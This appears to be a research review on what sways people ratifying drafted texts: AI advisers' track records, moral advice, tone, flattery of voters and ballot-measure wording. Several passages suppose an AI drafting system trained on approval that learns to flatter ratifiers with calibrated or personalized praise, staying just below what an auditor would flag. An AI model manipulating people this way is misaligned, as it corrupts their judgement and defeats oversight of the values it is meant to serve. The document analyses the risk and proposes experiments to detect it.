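| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Students lost trust in the assistant as they learned of its mistakes. Even so, in the last conversation they followed the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row 61 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that students would have switched answers about 40 per cent of the time by chance, because they had been so unsure. Across all three groups, average confidence on the last question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while accuracy fell from 51 to 47 per cent.

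Without feedback, an assistant's bad record made no reliable difference to how often people followed it. They followed a consistently wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time and a consistently right one 38 per cent of the time. Students in the second experiment had four conversations to notice a problem, on questions they had answered with great confidence, but this did not help them.

Jones and colleagues did not vary how sure the assistant sounded, so this is evidence about track records and only indirectly about tone. They cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on human advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy. To make that comparison, people need to know when the adviser was right. People ratifying a value statement usually don't know this, like the students who got no feedback. However, they read a fixed text, which may persuade them less, since Jones and colleagues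 found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer.

Students who had used the consistently wrong assistant knew that it was often wrong, but rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. Someone who notices that an AI system has made a false claim about users' preferences may likewise conclude that it was badly informed, and keep trusting its judgement about values.

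### Moral advice with and without reasons

Moral advice offers a closer comparison, since it too has no answer key. Krügel and colleagues asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants read advice before answering. In a 2 × 2 × 2 design, the researchers independently varied three things: whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, whether it came with an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". ChatGPT had written all of the advice in December 2022.

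The table shows the percentage of the 1,269 participants in each condition who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Named source | Argument included | Advice in favour | Advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Reversing the advice on a question of life and death changed the share in favour by between 43 and 59 percentage points. Adding an argument did not increase this effect, as the average change was 50 points with an argument and about 56 without one. By a rough calculation from the published figures, arguments could have added about three points at most.

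The advice with an argument was several sentences longer than the advice without one, but it was not more persuasive. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice did find it more plausible with an argument, rating it 4.31 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.49 without one. Arguments therefore seemed to work when judged by plausibility ratings, but not when judged by their effect on people's moral judgements. Ratings and votes on value statements could differ in the same way.

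Krügel and colleagues think that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, so they welcome any advice that gets them out of one and justify their choice afterwards. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. If it is right, the effect may be smaller for ratifiers, who can reject a draft or ask for another without choosing between two deaths. The experiment also used only one dilemma, and earlier advice on that dilemma had been unusually influential.

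Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They had people in Russia hear other answers to 18 dilemmas before giving their own. One group heard six actors, posing as participants, all give the same answer. Two other groups heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI system. For one group, the voice gave only an answer. For the other, it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to "harm minimization". On most of the dilemmas, the answers people heard went against what a separate control group had said.

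Venerina and colleagues report that the AI voice that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than the AI voice that gave none. Their measure makes this hard to assess. They describe it as the distance between a person's answers and the control group's, and treat a small distance as a sign of conformity. But they chose the AI's answers to contradict the control group, so by that description a small distance would mean that people resisted the AI. The study also had 165 participants across four groups, far fewer than the study by Krügel and colleagues, which simply measured what people answered.

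Both results could still be right. Interviews suggest that people who heard answers without reasons took the AI for a "soulless machine" or one that still needed training, while those who heard reasons thought it knew moral norms. People may need reasons to take a voice seriously when it keeps giving strange answers, but may not need them for a single recommendation on a familiar dilemma. If so, reasons would help an AI system most when its ratifiers found something in its value statement odd.

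The result was clearer for spoken answers. Among people who faced the human majority, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote down privately. With the AI voice, the figure was 2.6 per cent when the AI gave reasons and 0.8 per cent when it did not. People evidently felt little need to please the AI. A secret ballot, which protects voters from social pressure, would therefore not reduce any influence an AI system has on their private judgements.

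### Warm and competent tones

Researchers who study chatbots often distinguish warmth (seeming friendly and well-meaning) from competence (seeming capable). *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews literature showing that both help a chatbot persuade people to donate to charity, and that a warm tone nudges people who are very unsure towards accepting an AI system's answers. The paper concludes from earlier work that warmth affects trust more than competence does.

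*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports the reverse. Moving from the lowest to the highest level raised trust by 2.3 points for competence and 0.6 for warmth. All of the reliable gain from warmth came between the lowest and middle levels, so a drafter might gain some trust by making a cold text friendly but little more by making it effusive. Competence is harder to classify as a surface feature. If a chatbot seems competent because it gives better answers, people have good reason to trust it more.

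In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, mostly students aged 18 to 20, who imagined asking a chatbot for moral advice on matters such as abortion or a conflict between religion and personal choice. Those who found chatbots more likable or more intelligent also tended to credit them with more ability to tell right from wrong. Both associations were small (standardized coefficients of 0.21 for likability and 0.20 for intelligence).

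Participants in this survey did not read advice in a warm or a cold tone. The same people rated likability, intelligence and morality in one questionnaire, so someone enthusiastic about chatbots in general would rate all three highly. The survey can't replace a matched comparison on the tone of moral advice, though it is a reason to run one.

### When an AI style loses

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) came closer to a matched comparison in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, and the AI style did badly. They wrote three versions of the same advice for each of eight situations, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning the same. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the expert version was structured around principles, and the peer version sounded like a member of an online forum drawing on personal experience. The researchers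 also varied whether readers saw a correct label, a false one or none.

The 285 American participants rated the expert style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The exception was how well the advice acknowledged risks. Without labels, the expert style still scored higher on eight of the ten, so readers were responding to the writing and not just to the named source.

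Readers found the forum style easier to read than the AI style, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did not trust it more or say they were more likely to rely on it. They also thought its author was less knowledgeable. Easier reading therefore did not increase approval when the text lacked signs of expertise. This fits the weak and inconsistent effects of fonts on moral judgement, though the forum style differed from the other styles in many ways besides ease of reading.

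The researchers constructed the styles themselves, so the results don't show that professional planners write more persuasively than current AI systems. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who discussed questions with an adviser followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. Even if an AI system's default style were less persuasive, that wouldn't protect ratifiers for long. Any capable language model can write in the structured, principled manner that Kapadia and colleagues' readers preferred, and learning from approval would tend to push a system towards it.

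## Flattering portrayals of the people asked to ratify

A drafter can also change how a value statement describes the people who will vote on it. A flattering portrayal presents them as wise, fair or otherwise admirable. The flattering version of the promise rule, for example, addresses its readers as people too fair-minded to accept excuses. Such praise is not about the rule, whereas length and tone can at least hint at how much work went into it.

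Psychologists treat such praise as a form of ingratiation, which Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* defines as behaviour meant to make another person like you. The motive matters more than the act, so helping a friend study is ingratiation if you want to borrow the friend's car afterwards. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) similarly defines flattery as praise, accurate or not, given in order to be liked for personal gain. Whether an AI system has motives is debatable, but if developers train it to win votes and praise wins them, it will tend to praise the voters whether or not they deserve it.

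### Why praise might win votes

Rogers and colleagues review several explanations of why flattery works. People find it hard not to like someone who thinks highly of them. They may also feel indebted and repay a compliment with a favour. Praise usually fits their good opinion of themselves, so they seldom ask why someone offered it. Refusing a request also feels uncomfortable, partly because people don't want to seem uncaring.

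Some of these explanations apply to a ballot better than others. A secret vote removes most of the discomfort of refusing, because nobody sees who refused. Ratifiers may not feel they owe a machine anything, although people do respond to praise from computers. In a 1997 experiment by BJ Fogg and Clifford Nass, people judged a computer more favourably after it flattered them, even though the researchers had told them its feedback had nothing to do with their work.

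People want to think well of themselves even when nobody is watching and they owe nobody anything. Someone who votes against "We are a people who keep our word" may feel that they are admitting they don't keep theirs, even if they actually object to an exception in the next clause.

That wish also makes targets of flattery slow to notice it. According to Vonk, onlookers tend to recognize ingratiation quickly, while the person receiving it is less suspicious because it satisfies a desire for self-enhancement. Often the flatterer is unaware of it too. Since both are pleased, neither has much reason to examine the flattery. A drafting system could likewise flatter its ratifiers without anyone planning it.

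People also accept descriptions of themselves as accurate on very little evidence. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then gave them all the same text, taken largely from an astrology book, as their individual results. It said, among other things, that they prided themselves on thinking independently. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. The text also mentioned weaknesses, so its vagueness probably mattered as much as its praise. But later experiments have generally found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones.

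A drafter could open a value statement with "You care about fairness, but you know that rules sometimes have to bend." Almost any group would recognize itself in that sentence, so the drafter could have written it without reading any interviews. But if ratifiers take it as a sign that the drafter has understood them, they may trust the rule that follows.

### How much flattery changes judgements

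Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis of earlier experiments, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of someone's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked that person. The forum post *Political Skills which Increase Income* reports that, across the 69 studies Gordon analyzed, flattery improved evaluations by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and agreeing with the other person's opinions improved them by 0.23. Both worked less well when people noticed the motive.

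Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. According to the post, the average effect of ingratiation in real workplaces was negative. According to a comment under the post, the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon controlled for how obvious the ingratiation was, so the negative effect may arise because colleagues see through each other more easily than strangers do.

Gordon's distinction between liking and performance matters for value statements because a ratifier is supposed to judge whether a text is good, which is closer to rating someone's work than to deciding whether one likes them. If the same pattern holds, praising ratifiers will make them like the drafter more, but will have less effect on how they rate the draft.

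### One sentence of praise in a political speech

Most flattery research concerns one person complimenting another. A statement that thousands of people read has to praise them as a group, as politicians do. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, tested this in two experiments in Italy. (The title is the Latin name for winning an audience's goodwill at the start of a speech.)

In the first experiment, 63 students at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia imagined an election for a student representative on the university's board. They read about 250 words of a speech by a fictitious candidate, Paolo Alberti. Some read a version given in their own department, in which Alberti said he expected to gather many good ideas there because he had always valued its students. Others read the same compliment in a speech to the philosophy department, to which none of them belonged. The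 rest read a speech with no compliment and no named department.

The students then rated Alberti on six adjectives, such as "skilled" and "sincere", and said whether they would vote for him. Cavazza and Guidetti averaged the answers into one score from 1 to 7.

| Version of the speech | Average score |
|---|---|
| Praise for the reader's own department | 5.31 |
| Praise for the philosophy department | 4.98 |
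| No praise | 4.61 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. It was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but with roughly 21 students per version, the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.4. Part of the difference may also have come from naming the students' department, which the speech without praise did not do.

The second experiment varied the compliment and the audience independently. Cavazza and Guidetti had 175 students read a speech of about 120 words by a candidate for national office. The candidate addressed either university students or farmers, with or without first calling them a resource for the country and praising their creativity and intelligence.

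| Audience of the speech | With praise | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| University students | 4.52 | 4.27 |
| Farmers | 4.34 | 4.02 |

Praise raised the average score from 4.15 to 4.43, about a third of a standard deviation, which is close to Gordon's average for flattery. The effect only just reached significance (p = 0.046), and praise accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.03). The analysis left out 41 students who could not remember which audience the candidate had addressed. Students answered that question after reading the speech, and praise had improved memory for the speech in the first experiment, so leaving these students out may have made the groups slightly less comparable.

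Praising farmers helped the candidate with students about as much as praising students did. The students had received no compliment in that case, so a tendency to like people who like us can't explain the result. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that readers attribute to speakers the qualities that speakers see in others, so someone who speaks kindly of farmers seems kind. A value statement could also benefit from praising people who aren't voting on it. For example, a hospital's statement praising its nurses might win over patients and accountants too.

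Readers in both experiments rated the praising speech as no more manipulative or hypocritical, and they did not appear to think about it more deeply. In the second experiment, praise also made no difference to how far students felt that the candidate represented people like them and their values. This is probably the most informative result for value statements, because it is the closest either experiment came to measuring whether readers shared a commitment. With 134 students, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

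Both experiments measured how people felt about a speaker and did not ask them to endorse a text. The score also combined the candidate's image with the intention to vote, so it can't show whether praise changed votes. An earlier experiment in *The Tone Dilemma* (Cavazza, 2017) measured image and voting intention separately. The 138 participants read a speech in which a candidate for mayor called a rival upright and smart, attacked the rival, or simply mentioned the rival. The three versions differed slightly in how likable and trustworthy the candidate seemed, though not quite significantly, and did not differ reliably in how likely people were to vote for the candidate. The experiment tested praise for a rival rather than for voters, but it suggests that a speaker can seem nicer without directly gaining votes.

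Some groups may respond to praise more than others. Cavazza and Guidetti expected a stronger effect among students who identified closely with their group, but did not find one. Collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and that other people fail to recognize it, might be a better predictor than attachment to the group. Someone who holds that belief might welcome a draft that gives the group this recognition and resent one that doesn't. Cavazza and Guidetti did not measure collective narcissism, so this is only a prediction for value statements, but a system that had read people's interviews could easily find out which groups feel undervalued.

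### A description of "us"

The compliments in these speeches were separate from the candidate's proposals. In a value statement, a sentence such as "We are a people who keep our word, even when it costs us" is both a compliment and a commitment.

Ratifiers may also read such a sentence as an ideal to live up to. A constitution that calls its citizens free and equal is often stating an ideal, and removing the phrase would remove a commitment. A drafter can keep the ideal without the praise by writing "We want to keep our word, even when it costs us." This commits the group to the same conduct as the flattering version, but doesn't claim that the group already lives up to it. If people approve of the flattering version more, the compliment is the most likely reason.

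The "we" form also makes praise harder to recognize, because the statement seems to come from the group itself even if an AI system wrote every word. When a candidate compliments an audience, the audience knows who is speaking and what that person wants. Ratifiers may accept the sentence "we are honest" even if they would be wary of an AI system that told them they were honest.

### When people see through the praise

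Cavazza and Guidetti's onlookers liked the flatterer, but onlookers in other experiments were much more cynical. Across seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively believed the flattery. They then saw the leader as less competent and the organization as less fair.

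The difference may lie in what the flatterer stood to gain. An employee who praises the boss plainly depends on the boss, and Vonk notes that such dependence alerts onlookers to an ulterior motive. The students who read the speech to farmers knew almost nothing about the candidate and had nothing to lose if he succeeded. A drafter who needs the ratifiers' approval resembles the employee. If a small committee ratifies a statement on behalf of many people, a text that praises the committee's wisdom might please its members but make everyone else doubt the committee's judgement.

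Flattery can work even on people who see through it. The trade magazine *Medical Economics* describes an experiment in which 55 students read an overly flattering mailing from a shop. Although the shop obviously wanted their custom, the students rated it higher after reading the mailing, both when they had little time to think and a few days later. The effect was stronger in students who had engaged in self-criticism and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation.

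The blog post *Does insincere flattery work?* quotes the abstract of a paper that offers an explanation. People who notice the motive correct their stated opinion, but their first, favourable reaction survives and has more influence on what follows. If this is right, ratifiers could say in a survey that the praise had not affected them and still vote for the draft because of it. Delaying the vote by a few days might not help much.

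### AI systems that take the user's side

Experiments on AI systems have mostly studied sycophancy, which includes both praise and agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, three experiments with a total of 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four real disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

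People rated the affirming replies about 9 per cent better in two of the experiments and about 15 per cent better in the other. They also trusted the affirming system more and, in the live conversations, were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Those who had chatted with the affirming system rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who had chatted with the disapproving one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologize or make amends.

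Cheng and colleagues wrote warm and neutral versions of the replies and found that tone did not change how right people felt or how they rated the reply. Both depended on whose side the reply took. People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI system than when they thought a person had written it, but it still influenced them.

The 9 per cent could come from people liking praise, disliking being told they are wrong, or both. There was no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The two replies also gave opposite verdicts, so they differed in more than praise. Value statements seldom criticize the people asked to ratify them, so a drafter needs to know whether praise wins more approval than no praise.

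Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to answering this by including a language model's ordinary behaviour. They tested four versions of the model. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with and validate the user even if that made it less accurate. The fourth had no such instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

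The accuracy-first version did worst. Its average rating was 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, even though the most sycophantic version gave in far more often in a separate test where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. In that test, the most sycophantic version ended with the right answer 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 81.9 per cent for the accuracy-first one.

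The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, which may be why extra sycophancy did not raise ratings. In one test, the ordinary model agreed with users' stated opinions 72 per cent of the time, while an indifferent model would have agreed about half the time. Ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing with them or for its tone.

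Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that heavy praise earned less trust than mild support. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI system's reply at one of five levels of validation. Replies at the low end questioned the user's view, those in the middle offered limited and polite support, and those at the top glorified the user. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the praise grew heavier. Perceived warmth also peaked at mild support in most cases, but in conflicts over personal relationships it rose again at the most extreme praise.

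All three papers found that people rate a critical system poorly, but they differ on whether strong affirmation also hurts ratings. Yu and Rau used a language model to write examples of excessive affirmation, so their strongest replies were probably more effusive than anything Cheng and colleagues or Naveed and Fain showed people. Their participants also read about conflicts instead of having their own conversations, which may have made them more detached. Yu and Rau's levels of affirmation differed both in how much the reply praised the user and in how far it took the user's side, so participants may have been reacting to bias instead of praise.

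### What a drafter would learn from the curve

It is tempting to conclude from Yu and Rau's results that flattery limits itself. But a system that learned the curve would simply stop at the top. Suppose that an amount of praise x changes a reader's approval by

2px − x²

where p is the amount that this reader likes best. Approval is highest when x = p, where the gain is p². A reader who dislikes any praise at all has p = 0, and a good drafter would leave that reader alone. For everyone else, the best draft contains some praise, but not enough to put them off. An auditor who searched the drafts for gushing would find nothing wrong.

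Readers differ in how much praise they like. Suppose half of the ratifiers like 1 unit best and half like 3. The best single text contains 2 units and raises average approval by 4. If the system instead writes each person an introduction with the amount they like best, the halves gain 1 and 9, for an average of 5. In this model, the advantage of personal introductions over a single text always equals the variance of p, the amount of praise a person likes best, so it grows as people's preferences differ more.

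The drafter can also shift the point at which more praise stops winning approval. Readers in Yu and Rau's study quickly noticed when mild support turned into taking sides, and one of the questions that measured this asked whether the praise felt performative or exaggerated. A compliment may feel like neither if it cites evidence, such as "Most of you said you would give up money to keep a promise", or if it appears in a subordinate clause, such as "Because you take other people's interests seriously, you will want an exception for serious harm." The system would not need many human readers to find such phrases, because when Yu and Rau asked four language models to rate the same replies, the models also ranked the five levels in the intended order, though their scores differed somewhat from people's.

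Even a modest effect could decide a vote. If praise raised approval of a text by a third of a standard deviation, as much as it raised liking for Cavazza and Guidetti's candidate, support would rise from, say, 45 to about 58 per cent. This assumes praise increases endorsement of a text as much as it increases liking for a speaker, which Gordon's results give some reason to doubt.

Praise might also change the ratifiers. Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer of themselves after one exchange, and the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People who have just read that they are exceptionally considerate may see less need for a rule that an AI system warn them when a request would hurt someone else. If they reject the rule and the feeling lasts, asking them again later will not reveal the mistake.

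### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how much a value statement praised the people asked to ratify it. The political speeches contained no rule for listeners to endorse, and the AI systems changed their verdicts along with their compliments. A matched comparison would add praise to a rule while keeping its commitments the same.

Researchers could use the promise rule and its worse rival, which lets the company cancel any promise. Each would begin with one of three sentences of 18 words:

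> You know what it is to rely on someone's word, and you are too fair-minded to accept excuses.

> Teachers know what it is to rely on someone's word, and they are too fair-minded to accept excuses.

> Some people use AI systems at work, others use them at home, and many use them for both.

The last sentence controls for length. The sentence about teachers, shown to people who don't teach, would test whether praise works by making the drafter seem kind, as it apparently did with the farmers. Two rules and three openings make six versions, and each participant would read one at random.

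Half of the participants would say whether they endorse the statement. The other half would read the same statement, then see the rule alone and say whether AI systems should follow it. If praise raised approval only in the first group, people would be agreeing with the compliment, whereas a rise in both groups would mean that praise had changed their view of the rule. The researchers should also ask participants what the rule allows in a few cases, to check that the praise had not distracted them from reading it.

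Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Cavazza and Guidetti's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a third of a standard deviation, researchers need about 145 people for each of the two openings. If the outcome is a yes-or-no vote and praise raises support from 50 to 55 per cent, they need about 1,600 for each. Testing whether praise helps the worse rule more than the better one requires even more people, because researchers must compare two differences, each with its own error.

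A second experiment could test whether people approve of a flattering "we" because it is true or because it is pleasant. Researchers would survey a group about how its members treat promises, then write two accurate descriptions from the answers. One might say that most members had kept a promise to their own disadvantage, and the other that most had broken one to avoid trouble. Each description would introduce the same rule, and a third version would present the rule alone. Ratifiers who value accuracy should prefer either description to none. If only the flattering description gained votes, its accuracy could not fully explain the gain.

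To test whether approval won by praise lasts, the researchers could ask the same people to vote again a month later, after hearing the strongest objections to the rule. They could test approval won by padding in the same way.

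## Votes on ballot measures

Long before AI systems could write, people were ratifying texts drafted by others. A ballot measure is a proposed law, constitutional amendment or public loan that citizens accept or reject directly. All fifty American states and 113 countries allow some form of it, according to *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording* (Shulman, Sweitzer and colleagues, 2022). Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability analyses* counts 644 statewide measures in the United States between 2017 and 2025. Ballot measures provide by far the largest record of people ratifying drafted texts, and the votes have real consequences.

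### Who writes the question

State legislatures put many measures on the ballot. In some states, citizens can also draft a proposal and collect enough signatures to force a vote. The full law may run to many pages, but voters in the booth usually see only a title and a short summary or question.

People with a stake in the result often write the ballot summaries. Of the measures in Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2020*, state legislatures wrote the wording of 56, attorneys general 27, secretaries of state 19, state boards or offices 17, and the measures' own proponents 8. Some states require a second official to approve the text. California law requires the state's attorney general to describe citizens' initiatives impartially, but Elmendorf and Spencer note in *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* that commentators often accuse the attorney general of choosing misleading language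 to help or hurt a measure.

### Hard wording and skipped votes

Ballot wording is usually hard to read. Researchers often score it with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Your State's Ballots Difficult to Understand?*, the average American reads at about an eighth-grade level, but the average statewide ballot measure between 1997 and 2007 required a seventeenth-grade level, or a year of graduate school. In 2025 the average ballot title scored 21, the highest since Ballotpedia (2025) began tracking scores in 2017.

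These grades result partly from fitting a whole proposal into one sentence. A 50-word question with 1.7 syllables per word scores about 24. If the same words could be split into two 25-word sentences, the question would score about 14.

Reilly and Richey (2011), in *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off*, scored the readability of 1,211 statewide measures. After accounting for other known causes of skipping, they found that more voters skipped the measures that were harder to read. They did not test whether hard wording changed the votes of people who did answer.

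Wording that makes voters skip a measure can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 52 out of 100 voters favour a measure and 48 oppose it. If the wording makes 8 supporters and 2 opponents skip it, the measure loses by 46 votes to 44. A drafter who knew which ratifiers would skip a confusing text could win by writing one that confused mainly the opponents.

### Common words and support

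Shulman and colleagues studied whether voters supported measures as well as whether they skipped them. They brought 240 registered Ohio voters into a laboratory and asked them to vote on real measures from other states as if they were in a voting booth. Half voted on 40 measures from 2012 and 2014, and half on 24 measures due to appear on ballots in November 2018. The researchers chose measures that had no campaign spending and did not concern moral issues, so that participants would know little beyond the text.

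Shulman and colleagues measured difficulty by how often each word appears in a large collection of English fiction. Measures with more common words felt easier to read, and people were more likely to support measures that felt easy. But when the researchers used Flesch-Kincaid grades instead, they found no such pattern. Unfamiliar words may therefore matter more for support than long sentences do, even though the grades predicted voters skipping a measure in Reilly and Richey's much larger collection.

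It is hard to tell whether ease of reading increased support. Participants voted first and rated ease afterwards, so they may have found a measure easy to read because they liked it. They also read different measures, not different versions of the same one. The researchers adjusted for how familiar, interesting and important other people found each measure, but they acknowledge that the measures may have differed in other ways. In the second group, measures with common words got less support than the model would predict from how easy participants found them to read.

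The laboratory vote matched the real election result on 55 of the 64 measures, or 86 per cent. Anyone who predicted that every measure would pass would still have been right 77 per cent of the time, because 49 of the 64 passed. The match is also weak evidence about the effect of wording, since participants read the same proposals as the real voters and might have agreed with them for other reasons.

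As part of the same project, the researchers tracked participants' eyes, which linger on words that are unfamiliar or hard to fit into a sentence. *Eye Movements Predict Large-Scale Voting Decisions* (Coronel, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) compared these recordings with 137.7 million real votes on the 64 measures. In the first group of measures, an increase of one standard deviation in looking time went with rises of about 0.4 percentage points in both abstention and opposition at the polls.

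In the second group, opposition rose by about 0.3 points and abstention by about 0.1. The rise in abstention appeared only after Coronel and colleagues adjusted for events they had not planned for, such as late campaign spending and newspaper editorials. Effects this small rarely change the outcome of a vote. About 10 per cent of measures between 2012 and 2014 had a winning margin of 1 to 5 per cent, and a shift of 0.4 points would not have reversed any of those.

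Even these small effects are less certain than they look. The calculations allowed for each participant reading many measures, but each measure had only one election result, however many participants read it. With only 64 results, a few unusual measures could make a large difference.

### Rewriting the same proposal

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving different people different versions of one proposal. Shockley and Fairdosi did this in *Power to the People?* (2015) with an invented state initiative on energy technologies. The complex version described a biofuel made from "lignocellulose, a structural material composed mainly of cellulose, hemicellulose, and lignin". The simple version described bacteria breaking down plant material and waste in a tank, much as fermentation produces alcohol for drinks.

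In the second experiment, 520 people read the complex version, the simple version, or the simple version in small grey italics. They answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Ease of understanding | Likelihood of voting | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.86 | 5.79 | 5.08 |
| Simple, in a hard-to-read font | 4.37 | 5.51 | 5.03 |
| Complex | 3.06 | 5.06 | 4.56 |

Complex wording reduced support by about 0.4 standard deviations. The font made people slightly less likely to say they would vote, but had no reliable effect on support. Only the font comparison kept the words the same. The complex and simple versions described the same technologies but gave readers different information. Someone who learns that a fuel is made from waste may have a good reason to like it, so the drop in support could come from poorer understanding as well as from lower processing fluency.

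In the first experiment, the complex version also raised people's trust in the state's energy agencies by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. Shockley and Fairdosi had expected this, on the theory that people who feel unable to understand an issue like to believe that someone else is in control. A hard-to-understand statement of values might likewise lose votes while making readers more willing to leave the subject to experts.

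### What voters already know

Plain wording doesn't always raise support. Shulman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goldberg and Carmichael gave people simple or complex versions of policies. People who already agreed with a policy supported it more when the wording was simple, while those who disagreed rated the simple version lower than the complex one, as one would expect if plain wording helps people see what they are voting on. But people with no prior opinion also preferred the simple versions.

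A drafter can also describe the same law in more or less attractive terms. Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested this in a 2015 survey experiment on two well-known measures, California's ban on same-sex marriage and a Colorado measure on public funding for abortion. Burnett says in The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* that they chose issues on which voters should have been hard to persuade, and that simple changes to the text still had significant effects. But Shulman and colleagues report that these effects shrank when participants also received the kind of information a campaign provides, such as endorsements.

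A real election in California provided a similar test in 2010. A court ordered changes to the ballot wording of two propositions, but Fresno County did not make them, so its voters read different text from the rest of the state. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015) reports that the wording affected votes on a measure that attracted little attention, but not on Proposition 23, which was the subject of a heavy campaign and would have overturned the state's global-warming law.

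Education may also make people less susceptible to wording. *State ballot questions and the power of wording*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarizes an experiment on same-sex marriage in which a measure's title mainly affected whether people abstained and had little effect on college graduates.

Wording can most easily win approval for a statement of values when the ratification vote is held without public argument. An organization that sends its members a draft and a voting link, with no opposing case, recreates the conditions in which Burnett and Kogan found the largest effects of wording.

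### One added line in Texas

The best evidence from real elections comes from a 2019 Texas law. It required the ballot text of every school bond (a loan that a school district repays mostly from property taxes) to include the words "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE". Other local bonds did not need this line. Heller and Lyon (2026), in *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment*, compared the two groups across 5,053 bond elections between 2012 and 2024.

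| Share of bonds that passed | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| School bonds | 76% | 63% |
| Other local bonds | 92% | 88% |

School bonds fell by 13 points and other bonds by 4. If both would have fallen equally without the line, the line caused the remaining 9 points. Heller and Lyon's full model gives almost the same figure, 9.1. They found a similar drop when they added North Carolina's bonds as a comparison, which makes it less likely that the pandemic caused the drop by turning voters against school spending.

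The whole effect came from November elections, where the passage rate fell by 22.8 points. Heller and Lyon suggest that many November voters know little about the bonds and rely on the ballot text. Another possible reason is that voters at other times of year tend to be older, and Texas law protects homeowners aged 65 and over from such tax increases.

The line did not change what the districts would borrow or build, but it drew attention to a real cost, so voters who turned against a bond were not necessarily making a mistake. To find out whether they were, Heller and Lyon asked 1,485 Texans about an invented school bond. The line alone reduced support by 12 points. When it came with an estimate of $110 a year for a $100,000 home, support fell by 18.4 points, but when the estimate was $1.10 a year, support did not reliably change.

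People who saw the line without a figure therefore reacted as if the increase would be substantial. The line brought their votes closer to what they would have chosen with full information if the increase really was substantial, but pushed them further away if it was tiny. Researchers could test a value statement the same way, by showing some ratifiers only the draft and others the draft with a plain account of its consequences, and then seeing which phrases move the first group's votes away from the second's.

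### Long texts and detailed texts

Shockley and Fairdosi cite work by Dubin and Kalsow, who found that people vote "no" more often on longer ballot measures and on those further down the ballot. Experiments on persuasion, by contrast, often find that people who are not very involved favour the message with more arguments. Long measures may do worse partly because they propose complicated laws, which give voters more to object to.

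Yet Braidwood (2018), in *You Want to Spend My Money How?*, found that people were more likely to support spending measures that specified what the money was for. Braidwood's 2016 conference draft gives the wording of all four pairs of measures, so their length and difficulty can be compared with the votes they received. The first two pairs went to 341 students and the other two to 689 students and online participants.

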